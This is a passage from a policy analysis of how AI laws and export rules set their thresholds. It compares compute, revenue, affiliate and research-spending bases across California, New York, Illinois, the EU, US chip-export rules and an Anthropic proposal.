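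SB 53 at first had no revenue test and covered anyone who had trained at least one model above 10^26 operations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, amendments then added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September the threshold had risen to $500 million. In its analysis that month, the committee lists the increase among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns.

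Those changes also reduced the number of models covered within each company. In the July version, one model above the threshold made a company a large developer, and its safety protocol had to address its general-purpose models as a whole and explain any exclusions. The enacted law covers only models that are themselves above 10^26, so a company's smaller models are exempt however large the company is.

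Legislators also made the thresholds harder to change. The July bill would have let the state's attorney general redefine a large developer by regulation. Under the final version, the California Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and makes recommendations, but only the legislature can change them. The department must submit its first report by 1 January 2027. In May 2026, the department was still inviting comments, and its page on the review had no recommendations.

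The criteria for this review favour simple bases. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A fixed number of FLOP does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, because developers often keep their training compute secret. A threshold relative to the world's largest run would do worse on all three. The department must also follow any definition that Congress adopts, as far as it is consistent with SB 53's purposes.

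### Who counts as an affiliate

Under SB 53, a company's affiliates are those that control it, are controlled by it, or are under common control with it, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The law does not define control. American securities regulation defines affiliates in almost the same words and treats control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through shares, a contract or some other means. A court might well adopt that meaning, but SB 53 does not require it to.

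The simplest case is a subsidiary of a large company. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so all of Alphabet's revenue counts, including advertising, which brings in most of it, and fares from its robotaxi company, Waymo. DeepMind would meet the revenue threshold even with no sales of its own. The threshold Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would count only AI revenue and so exclude Waymo's fares.

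A minority investor's revenue usually doesn't count toward the $500 million threshold. Suppose a start-up has a frontier model and revenue of $80 million, and a retailer with $9 billion in sales owns 15% of its shares. If the retailer has no power to direct the start-up, it is not an affiliate, and the start-up stays below the threshold. If the retailer can appoint most of the board, it probably is an affiliate, and the total rises to $9.08 billion. Amazon and Google both own minority stakes in Anthropic, but Anthropic's own sales are far above $500 million, so it exceeds the threshold whether or not they are affiliates.

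An investment fund can link otherwise unrelated companies. If a fund controls both a small AI lab and a chain of hospitals, the two are under common control, so the hospitals' revenue counts toward the lab's total. A fund that owned only 10% of each would not normally link them.

xAI shows how little a takeover may change. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article from a technology policy think tank, names xAI's Grok 3 as the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025. SpaceX took over xAI a year later. As xAI's parent, SpaceX is plainly an affiliate, and it earns billions of dollars a year from rocket launches and satellite internet. But Elon Musk already controlled both companies, so their revenues probably belonged together under the common-control part of the definition before the deal. If SpaceX absorbed xAI into its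 own legal entity, SpaceX itself would be the developer and would owe the duties directly.

It is less clear whether Tesla is an affiliate of xAI. Musk runs Tesla but owns only a minority of its shares, so the answer depends on what counts as control. It doesn't affect whether xAI passes the threshold, because with SpaceX included, the group's revenue is already many times $500 million. A dispute over control matters only when a developer has a frontier model, modest revenue of its own, and an ambiguous relationship with a high-revenue company.

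Two smaller questions could matter near the revenue threshold. The first is whether sales within a group count. If a developer sells $300 million of services to its parent, and the parent sells $300 million to the public, the group's revenue is $600 million if internal sales count and $300 million if they don't. The definition's term, "gross revenues", doesn't settle this. The second is when a start-up bought by a large company becomes a large frontier developer. If the purchase happens in March, the start-up might become one at once, because its new parent had enough revenue the year before, or only the following January, after the first calendar year in which they were affiliates. Immediate coverage fits the wording a little better, since the definition counts the earlier revenue of the developer's current affiliates.

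### New York, Illinois and the federal draft

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, at first used a different base, the cost of compute, to decide which developers it covered. To count as a frontier model, a model had to take more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The definition also included models made by *distillation*, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output to give it similar capabilities.

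The legal news site Mondaq reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act, she agreed with legislative leaders to replace the developers' cost test with a threshold of $500 million in revenue. She wanted to align New York with California under a common benchmark. The Center for Data Innovation adds that amendments in March 2026 replaced the $100 million floor on a model's compute cost and the distillation clause with California's language. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

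The change altered which companies the law would cover. A lab that spent $400 million on compute but earned only $40 million is the kind of lab a cost test would target, but it falls well below the revenue threshold unless its affiliates have high revenue. The threshold also counts revenue from parent and sister companies, which has no bearing on what a training run cost.

A cost test also changes as chips get cheaper. At 10^18 operations per dollar, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs exactly $100 million, so New York's two original conditions for a model coincide. If the price per operation halves, the same run costs $50 million, and only runs above 2 × 10^26 FLOP meet both conditions. The dollar condition would therefore have raised the effective compute threshold over time without legislators voting on it. It would also have required agreement on how to price compute that a company gets from its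 own data centres or at a discount.

The original act included distillation to take into account the larger model from which a smaller one was distilled. A distilled model might take 10^24 FLOP to train and still have most of the abilities of a larger model that took 10^26. The original act could cover the distilled model because of its link to the larger one. Under the amended version, it isn't covered because its training compute is only a hundredth of the threshold. A company with more than $500 million in revenue still has duties for the larger model if it trained that model, but a different company that distilled it may have none.

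Illinois adopted the same design in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The compute threshold is the same, according to the Center for Data Innovation. A law firm's summary in the National Law Review (2026) puts the revenue threshold at $500 million, again including affiliates' revenue. The Illinois law goes further than California's by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. A company that newly crosses the threshold has 90 days to hire an auditor. A merger could therefore subject a developer to audits even if its own models and sales stay the same.

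From 2027, large frontier developers also need a current disclosure statement on file before they may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. The statement must include some ownership information, which should help the state identify the company's affiliates. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day. Even this requirement only triggers a paperwork duty, because a company that files may build a model of any size.

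The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives, would put the same definition into federal law. It would add no new base, but it could make the existing one harder to replace, because California's reviewers must follow a federal definition where they can.

### The EU's fixed line and its moving comparison

The EU AI Act combines a fixed number with a comparison to the frontier. It places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose *systemic risk*, which mainly means models with "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines those as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since that is hard to judge directly, Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

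A provider may rebut the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities fall short of the most advanced ones. For example, a model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP might have been among the best in the world in 2023. A provider that releases a similar model in 2027 would still be above the threshold, but could argue that its model no longer belongs in the category because much better ones exist. The same argument would fail in California, where a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP counts as a frontier model however far it falls behind the best ones.

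A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP therefore has to argue for any exemption, and whether it succeeds depends on how the model compares with the frontier. Because the number is fixed, developers know in advance when they will have to notify the Commission, which they wouldn't if the threshold were purely a fraction of the largest run. But the comparison still has the other weakness of frontier-relative thresholds, which is that a rival's better model strengthens a provider's case for an exemption even though the provider's own model is as dangerous as before.

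The Commission also has two powers that California's Department of Technology lacks. It can designate a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, based on criteria that include its number of users. And it can change the threshold to account for better algorithms and hardware, using a *delegated act*, which is a faster procedure than passing a new law.

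The Center for Data Innovation wants the United States to go further than Europe. It argues that 10^26, a figure President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced before any model had reached it, has no strong technical basis, and that models with identical capabilities can fall under different rules. It wants Congress to ask the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation for a regularly updated definition based on dangerous capabilities. Such a definition would target the harm more directly, but it would do poorly on California's first criterion, because a developer often can't know what a model will be able to do before training it. The European design is a reasonable compromise, as long as officials can judge the rebuttals well.

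Belonging to a corporate group does not affect this classification. A subsidiary of Alphabet and a start-up with no sales face the same test if they train the same model. The Act uses turnover later, to calculate fines.

The EU also has a rule for companies that modify other developers' models, with the original model's training compute as the base. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of that compute. This threshold is an indicative criterion for a significant change in the model, so it is less rigid than a statutory threshold. The modifier's duties are generally limited to what it changed, but if the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier takes on the systemic-risk duties too.

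Take an original that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A modifier crosses the line at 10^26. If it can't know or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a third of the systemic-risk threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Not knowing the size of the original would thus lower this company's line thirtyfold, and it has good reason to ask the original developer. (For originals without systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10^23 FLOP, the guidelines' usual mark of a general-purpose model.)

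When each model is measured against its predecessor, small modifications can add up to a large change. If three companies modify a model in turn, and each adds 30% to the compute of the version it received, the total reaches about 2.2 times the original, but none of the three crosses the threshold. Measuring each modification against the first model would put the second and third companies over the threshold, because their modifications use about 39% and 51% of that model's training compute.

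### Rented chips and the ultimate parent

The American rule on rented chips comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the country's export controls. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It covers companies based in Macau, China, Russia, Iran and 19 other countries under American arms embargoes, and companies whose *ultimate parent*, the company at the top of their chain of ownership, is based in one of them.

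The rule states its fixed limit as 12 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP), or roughly 760 H100s. A supplier needs a licence only if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, these companies access to more than that. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that four racks of Nvidia's newer GB300 systems are enough to exceed the limit.

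The rule adds up access per data centre, or per group of linked data centres, rather than per customer. Two unrelated Chinese companies that each rent 400 H100s at the same site take that site over the limit, but one company that rents 700 at each of two sites does not exceed it unless the sites are linked. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that data centres count as linked when they share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". Sites whose chips were combined for one large training run would probably meet that description, but sites running separate jobs might not.

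SB 53 counts affiliates to measure a developer's size, whereas the export rule uses the ultimate parent to decide whose access counts, regardless of the parent's size. Under the export rule, a company can be covered because of its ultimate parent but not because of its subsidiaries. For example, a Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company is covered, but a Singaporean parent is not covered merely because it owns a subsidiary in Beijing. The Beijing subsidiary is itself covered because of its location.

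Companies could try to avoid a test based on the ultimate parent through restructurings or spin-offs. BIS says it wants to prevent this, so it expects suppliers to obtain evidence that data centres have checked whether customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from the listed countries. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), interprets this as a broad view of the ultimate parent that covers control as well as ownership. If so, a Beijing company could not avoid the rule by selling most of its shares in a subsidiary while keeping the power to run it. The rule also covers some customers with no Chinese owner, such as a company that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese firm.

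A company's ultimate parent can also make it exempt. BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient's ultimate parent is American and the supplier files monthly reports. The remote-access rule does not cover chips in data centres in the United States, because they have not been exported.

The rule exempts chips used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. The two law firms describe the exemption slightly differently: Holland & Knight applies it to compute provided exclusively for that purpose, while WilmerHale applies it when the data centre provides computing power only for such a system. Under WilmerHale's description, a data centre that also rented out a few chips for training would lose the exemption for all its chips. The exemption could matter to large operators.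 According to ChinaTalk, DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and a heavy user of recommender systems.

BIS also has a test based on share of compute. It now interprets a 2023 rule as covering data centres where a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than 50% of total compute. This test and the fixed limit can give opposite results. A Chinese company that rents 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s has 60% of the compute but is below the fixed limit. If it rents 40,000 of 100,000, it is more than fifty times over the fixed limit with only 40% of the compute. The share test is stricter only for data centres with fewer than about 1,500 H100s.

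An operator could escape the share test by adding chips for other customers, just as a developer could inflate the base of a research cap. Adding chips does not raise the fixed limit, so this new test matters much more for the large clusters that advanced training requires.

Crossing either line requires a licence from BIS. The line works as a cap if BIS refuses every application, but is closer to a reporting duty if it approves them freely. BIS will decide case by case, and ChinaTalk observes that it has not stated what factors it will consider. BIS's authority is also in some doubt. WilmerHale points out that BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export controls, and that a bill to give it power over such rentals has not become law.

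### Caps on shares in export controls

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, contained true caps with a corporate group as the base. It let American and some allied companies get a single authorisation to build data centres in many countries. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), these companies had to keep at least 75% of their chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. The government announced that it would not enforce the rule before BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

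Under the regulatory text that CustomsMobile reproduces, the matching 25% cap is a share of the advanced chips owned by the company "and all its subsidiary and parent entities". That list omits sister companies, so it is narrower than California's definition of affiliates. The base also leaves out rented chips, so the cap in effect applied to cloud companies and not to the developers that rent from them.

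Under the cap, a group with a million H100-equivalents could put at most 250,000 of them in countries not counted as friendly, and at most 70,000 in any one such country, so using the full allowance required at least four countries. If the group doubled its fleet by building at home, its allowance in those countries grew to 500,000. The rule's purpose was to keep most computing power among allies, and growth at home served that purpose, so a cap on a share suited it. In a limit on dangerous research, letting the allowance grow this way would be a serious flaw.

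A chip export rule from January 2026 also used a relative base, in this case another country's purchases. The rule capped a supplier's total shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of its shipments of that product to customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). A company that sold Americans two million of a given chip could therefore sell up to one million to China. Because the cap applied to each product separately, China's allowance for a chip grew as American customers bought more of it and stopped growing once they moved on to a newer one.

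That cap preserved a ratio between the two countries' purchases of the same chip, but it could not hold China's computing power at a particular level. The fixed limit on rented chips does so for each data centre, though not for China as a whole.

### The laws by base

In the table, a "licence trigger" is a threshold above which a supplier needs a licence, so it acts as a cap on any supplier that cannot get one.

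| Law or rule | What it counts | Base | Whose activity | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, all frontier developers | Operations to train a model, including later changes | Fixed: 10^26 | Developer | Trigger |
| California SB 53, large frontier developers | Gross revenue last year, for those with a frontier model | Fixed: $500 million | Developer and affiliates | Trigger |
| New York RAISE Act, as signed | Training operations and compute cost of a model | Fixed: 10^26 and $100 million | Developer | Trigger, since replaced |
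| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Training operations, then revenue | Fixed: 10^26 and $500 million | As in California | Trigger |
| Illinois SB 315 | Training operations, then revenue | Fixed: 10^26 and $500 million | Developer; affiliates count for revenue | Trigger |
| Great American AI Act | Follows California's definition | Fixed: 10^26 | Developer | Trigger, in draft |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Operations to train a model | Fixed: 10^25, rebuttable by comparison with the most advanced models | Provider | Trigger |
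| European Commission guidelines | Compute used to modify a model | One-third of the original model's training compute | Modifier | Trigger |
| US rule on rented chips, 2026 | Computing power available to covered companies | Fixed: 12 million TPP | All covered customers of a data centre or linked data centres | Licence trigger |
| US rule of 2023, as BIS reads it | Computing power used by a covered company | 50% of the data centre's total compute | Main remote user | Licence trigger |
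| AI Diffusion Rule | Chips outside the US and friendly countries | 25% of the chips the group owns | Company, parents and subsidiaries | Cap, rescinded |
| US chip export rule, January 2026 | Shipments of a product to China and Macau | 50% of US shipments of that product | Supplier | Cap, as a licence condition |

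## Measuring the company instead of the model

Under the American state laws, a company's revenue matters only once the company has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should start with the company. *Entity-based regulation* applies to a business because of a feature of the business itself, such as its yearly spending on AI research, and then covers its risky activities as a whole. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published the paper in July 2025. Ball co-wrote it before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

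### Why lines drawn on models age badly

Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to reason before answering, and it beat other frontier models in maths and coding without the massive increase in training compute that many people had expected. The much smaller o1-mini also outperformed many frontier models in those fields, although it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Such models do better when they have longer to think, which uses inference compute that a training threshold doesn't count. A developer can also run hundreds of small models in parallel as one system. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that this is safer than running one large model just because each small model took less compute to train.

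Training compute has also become harder to define. When lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, the standard view was that pre-training took about 99% of the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20%, and many expected it to rise. This weakens Heim and Koessler's case for counting only pre-training, which relied on the earlier, lower estimate of post-training's share.

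Failed runs raise another problem. Suppose a training run needs 9 × 10^25 FLOP, but it crashes and the developer has to repeat a fifth of it. The chips then perform 1.08 × 10^26 operations in total, which is above a 10^26 threshold, even though the lost fifth added nothing to the finished model. Research automated by AI systems is even harder to handle. If a covered model designs a much more efficient architecture, its successor may be more capable and yet fall below the threshold. Lawmakers could cover the successor because of its origin, but they would then have to work out how much of the design came from the model rather than from people.

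Legislators can settle such questions, as California did when it chose to count later fine-tuning. But states may settle them differently, and each answer gives developers another way to stay just below the threshold. A law could refer directly to dangerous properties, such as a strong tendency to deceive, instead of compute. But developers would then have a reason not to look for these properties, because finding one would bring them under the law.

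Some risks don't come from the properties of any single model. A developer may guard an algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its internal safety systems. It may own a highly capable agent that lacks information about pathogens and a weaker model that has it, and the danger may come from using them together. Better ways of measuring training compute would not address these risks. However, these examples support company-wide duties more than a company-level trigger. A statute can apply to any company that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and still regulate how that company guards its secrets. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step.

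### Yearly spending as the trigger

The paper's sample statute defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only work on models intended to have human-like breadth and reasoning counts, which excludes a bank's fraud detector. Because the test includes planned spending, it avoids the delay in California's revenue test. A new lab that raises $3 billion and intends to spend half of it on such work this year would have duties from the start.

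Ball and Ramakrishnan borrow the approach from finance. A failure elsewhere in a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, so American regulators supervise many financial firms as whole companies, with rules that vary by size. By contrast, regulators can approve drugs one at a time because what a maker does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI systems are more like financial products, because developers keep changing them and one compromised system can damage others.

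A company-level trigger also avoids the need to define what counts as a new model. A rule that requires a report for each new model needs that definition, because developers constantly fine-tune, combine and re-release models. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found, and between those reports before any step likely to add a lot of capability or risk.

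According to the paper, a spending threshold should need revision less often than a compute threshold. This is plausible, but a fixed dollar threshold would still become outdated as spending grows. A developer at a fifth of the spending threshold would reach it in about 2.3 years if its research spending doubled every year. A developer at a fifth of a training compute threshold would reach it in half that time if the compute used in its runs grew fourfold a year, as it has for large runs since 2010.

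Companies might evade the trigger by splitting up their spending, such as by dividing $1.8 billion equally between two subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat such subsidiaries as one company, for example with the common-control tests in banking law, and that evasion would be conspicuous among so few companies. Their sample wording would still need a clause on affiliates, since it refers only to "an individual or entity". Common-control tests also would not cover two independent companies that each spend $600 million on the same model.

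They are more concerned by the objection that dangerous capabilities could spread to developers far behind the frontier. A $1 billion trigger would then miss many of the people who could do harm. They admit they have no very good answer to this, and suggest massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They still think frontier companies would need special rules, because their models would pose risks that others don't.

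### Revenue, and the investors' case for it

Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger measures how much a company spends on AI. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) propose measuring its revenue instead. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups and so benefits when regulation exempts them.

Their best argument is that a model's cost is hard to define when several developers helped make it. If one developer spends $40 million on pre-training and another spends $10 million on fine-tuning the result, it is unclear whether the second model cost $10 million or $50 million. Their example is a small model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on the output of DeepSeek's own reasoning model. They estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000, that the research behind the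 data cost millions, and that all the related research at both companies cost about $1 billion. By these estimates, the cost of one model can vary a millionfold depending on what a regulator includes.

They also argue that fixed technical thresholds become obsolete. In 2023, the campaign group Pause AI proposed requiring government approval for models with more than a billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Two years later, most commercial models exceeded that limit. Parameters are not operations, but the example shows how quickly such thresholds can become outdated. Revenue avoids both problems, and a company with plenty of it can afford lawyers and auditors.

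Much then depends on where the cutoff is set. Appenzeller and Perault concede that a low cutoff would catch young companies whose costs are still very high, and they criticise a Colorado proposal that sets it at $5 million. They are more favourable to a Texas proposal that sets it at $100 billion. At that level, a lab could earn $60 billion from the most capable models in the world and remain exempt.

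The weakness of any revenue threshold, high or low, is its timing. A lab has no sales while it trains its first model, tests it, and uses it internally for research, yet it could lose control of the model or have it stolen during that time. Appenzeller and Perault see it as an advantage that revenue reflects how people use AI rather than how developers build it. That makes sense if the harm comes from customers, but the threshold may take effect too late for theft or loss of control. Until then, it exempts even the best-funded start-ups.

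Lawmakers who choose revenue must also decide which revenue to count. Roll Call reports that the Great American AI Act, the federal discussion draft, sets its threshold at more than $500 million in gross revenue, as the states do. Lawmakers could instead count only revenue from AI. The table shows how the choice affects three invented companies that each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

| | Lab before its first sale | Retail group with a small AI unit | AI software company |
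|---|---|---|---|
| All revenue | None | $80 billion | $900 million |
| AI revenue | None | $40 million | $900 million |
| Yearly AI research spending | $3 billion | $400 million | $450 million |
| Over $500 million in all revenue | No | Yes | Yes |
| Over $500 million in AI revenue | No | No | Yes |
| Over $1 billion in AI research | Yes | No | No |

A threshold based on total revenue covers the retail group, which is reasonable if the aim is to find companies that can afford to meet the duties. Counting only AI revenue treats the group's AI unit like an independent lab of the same size.

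AI revenue is harder to check, though. Auditors examine a large company's total sales every year, but its accounts may not show how much came from AI. If a search company puts AI-written answers above its advertisements, it could attribute all, some or none of its advertising income to the model. A company near the threshold would choose the lowest figure it could defend. This matters most for technology conglomerates, which use AI to improve their existing products.

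### Research spending and total compute

A threshold on research spending covers the lab in the first column, and it includes the work that leads up to a model. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90% of a model's true cost comes before the final run. They use this to criticize thresholds on training cost, since one run is such a small part of the total. It is also a reason to count a company's research spending over a year, which includes failed attempts and experiments. Counting yearly spending also solves the attribution problem they raise. The company that spent $40 million on pre-training reports that amount, the one that fine-tuned reports its $10 million, and nobody has to work out what the final model cost.

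A threshold based on research spending requires accounting rules that don't yet exist. If a lab buys chips for $2 billion and expects them to last five years, it has spent $2 billion this year on a cash basis, or $400 million a year if it spreads the cost. With a threshold of $1 billion and no other spending, the lab would be above the threshold for one year under the first method and never under the second. If it rented the same chips, whether it crossed the threshold would depend on the rental price. The rules would also have to cover staff paid in shares, chips that do research at night and serve customers by day, and safety research. If safety research counted, a lab near the threshold could avoid regulation by cutting it. Tax authorities already argue with companies over what counts as research, usually because the company wants to claim more, whereas a lab trying to stay under the threshold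 would want to claim less.

Total compute tracks what a regulator worries about more closely than either sum of money does, because a chip can do the same amount of training whatever its owner paid for it. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion rents about 57,000 H100s for a year, but at $3 it rents about 38,000. A spending cutoff therefore lets a developer paying $2 use 50% more compute than one paying $3 before the law applies.

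Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI was so uncertain that an outsider couldn't have told whether the company exceeded a threshold of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A regulator could demand the figures and check them against cloud companies' invoices. But even accurate figures would include the compute that serves customers, so a company that only hosts other developers' models might have a huge number of chips and do no research.

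Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest yearly spending on compute as a trigger. This measure excludes salaries and data, so it leaves less to argue about than total research spending does, and it is documented in bills. It is probably accurate enough for a trigger, which only has to separate very large developers from the rest. A cap would need more accurate figures, because every extra chip counts against it.

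### Anthropic's combined test

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the source of the June triggers described earlier, combines a model-level condition with a company-level one. A developer meets both if it trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and has either $500 million a year in AI revenue, adjusted for inflation, or $1 billion a year in AI research spending.

Anthropic's test would cover the lab before its first sale and the AI software company in the table above, but exempt the retail group. California's upper tier would exempt the lab and cover the retailer. Anthropic's test is better suited to risk in both cases, since the lab does over seven times as much AI research as the retailer. However, the framework's scope provisions don't define "AI-derived" revenue or mention affiliates, so a group could try to keep its research spending and its AI sales in separate subsidiaries.

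The duties are heavier than California's. Covered developers would have to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish a risk report at least every six months, protect their models against theft, and bring in an independent evaluator. One enforcement option would let a government agency stop a developer from deploying more covered models until the developer corrects a violation.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in these rules, since it would have to follow them while competing with other developers, whether or not the rules covered them. It would bear compliance costs itself and proposes to exempt small rivals, which it would not do if it simply wanted to burden them. But the research-spending condition would catch a well-funded newcomer before it had earned anything, when compliance is most inconvenient. Anthropic also has much to gain from the details of any federal law. According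 to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), it spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

### Would a 10^25 line reach start-ups?

In October 2026, news outlets reported that Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill among members of Congress. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, objected to its compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as writing that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He also asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* covers his remarks at the end of November. The threshold is about one-hundredth of the roughly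 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and he argued that the costs would burden small developers more than rich ones.

He is right that 10^25 operations is no longer near the frontier. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, a hundredfold gap is about 3.3 years of growth. At 10^18 operations per dollar, a run of that size costs only $10 million, which many start-ups could raise. If compute were the only condition, the law would apply to them.

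The June framework sets conditions on both the model and the company. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* states that the rules "should apply only to" models above 10^25 FLOP from companies above the revenue or research-spending threshold. A start-up that has trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, has annual revenue of $30 million and spends $150 million on research would therefore be exempt, even though its model exceeds the compute threshold. It would stay exempt until its revenue grew about seventeenfold or its research spending almost sevenfold.

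The draft bill probably keeps the company-level condition, but the evidence is indirect. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters the bill represents the framework's proposals. The blog post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who calls the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" but adds that it doesn't include everything the company wants. The law firm Baker Botts repeats the revenue and research figures in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), but attributes them to the framework rather than the bill. The wording may also change, since Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic will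 revise the draft.

If the condition is there, it largely answers the point about costs. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. A company that spends $50 million on research would lose a fifth of its budget, but the condition exempts it. For a covered company, the cost is at most 2% of AI revenue or 1% of research spending. If the drafters left the condition out, Sacks's objection is correct and they should put it back.

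"Eventually" is the more interesting part of his claim because, as compute gets cheaper, nearly everyone who trains a general-purpose model will pass 10^25, and the company-level condition alone will have to determine who is covered. The revenue threshold rises with inflation, but AI companies have been growing much faster than prices. A firm with $50 million in AI revenue that doubles every year passes $500 million in a little over three years. By then it is a large business, so the rule would hardly be regulating start-ups, but it would cover more companies over time.

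It would grow much faster if modifying a model counted as developing it. A software company could then be covered for fine-tuning someone else's 10^26 FLOP model and selling $600 million of products built on it, even if the fine-tuning took very little compute. The framework doesn't specify whether fine-tuning counts as development. A rule like the European Commission's, which is based on the compute the modifier adds, would exclude this company.

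Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up meeting the company's proposed threshold. WIRED wrote that a handful of promising ones arguably could. Newcomer's *Anthropic’s Pending IPO Has Silicon Valley on the Edge of Its Seat* mentions a young lab, Flapping Airplanes, that raised $1 billion in a single round. Spread over two years, that would pay for $500 million of research a year, half the threshold. A few start-ups may reach the threshold after another round or two, but a company that can spend $1 billion a year on AI research can afford an evaluator.

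Sacks also gave his view of the frontier in a September post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic have a duopoly by any reasonable metric, citing market share, revenue growth and model capability. The first two describe the company rather than the model, so by his own account a higher company-level threshold might meet his concern better than a higher compute threshold would.

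Critics who want stricter regulation have attacked the draft for other reasons. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. Ramakrishnan called the draft "astonishingly bad", as thezvi reports in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino answered criticisms about overriding state laws, the government's power to block a model, how much harm justifies blocking one, and whether the draft takes account of recent incidents, but none about the choice of base.

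### Keeping compute as a first filter

Some defenders of compute thresholds meant them only to select which models developers must test, not to measure danger precisely. Heim and Koessler take this view, as does Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written shortly after the veto of SB 1047 in 2024. The Transformer article would raise the threshold as tests showed that models of a given size were safe. Testing every model regardless of size would be slow and expensive, and would hurt start-ups most.

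Transformer also argues that the alternatives are worse, because the number of users, a model's demonstrated impact and the money spent on it all track performance less closely than training compute does, and many such measures are available only after deployment. The timing objection is strong against revenue but much weaker against Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, because a company knows its research budget before it trains anything. The claim about performance is also weaker now, since the article appeared just as reasoning models were beginning to weaken the link between training compute and capability. The article anticipates this difficulty and suggests counting reinforcement learning or inference as well, or covering any model that performs as well as those above the threshold, though it admits that the last idea is a fudge.

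The two camps disagree less than they appear to, because a compute line can select models for testing while a company-level line selects businesses for audits and security rules. Anthropic's framework requires a developer to cross both lines before any of its rules apply, which leaves a gap. A company that spends $900 million a year on research and has little revenue is exempt whatever it trains. If it spends a tenth of that on its largest run, the run takes about 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the price used above. If it cuts back on experiments and spends half on that run, the run reaches 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, almost half the training compute of a leading model. Drafters could close this gap with a second, higher compute line, perhaps at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, above which a developer must test its model whatever its revenue or spending.

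## Counts of the models and developers that each base covers

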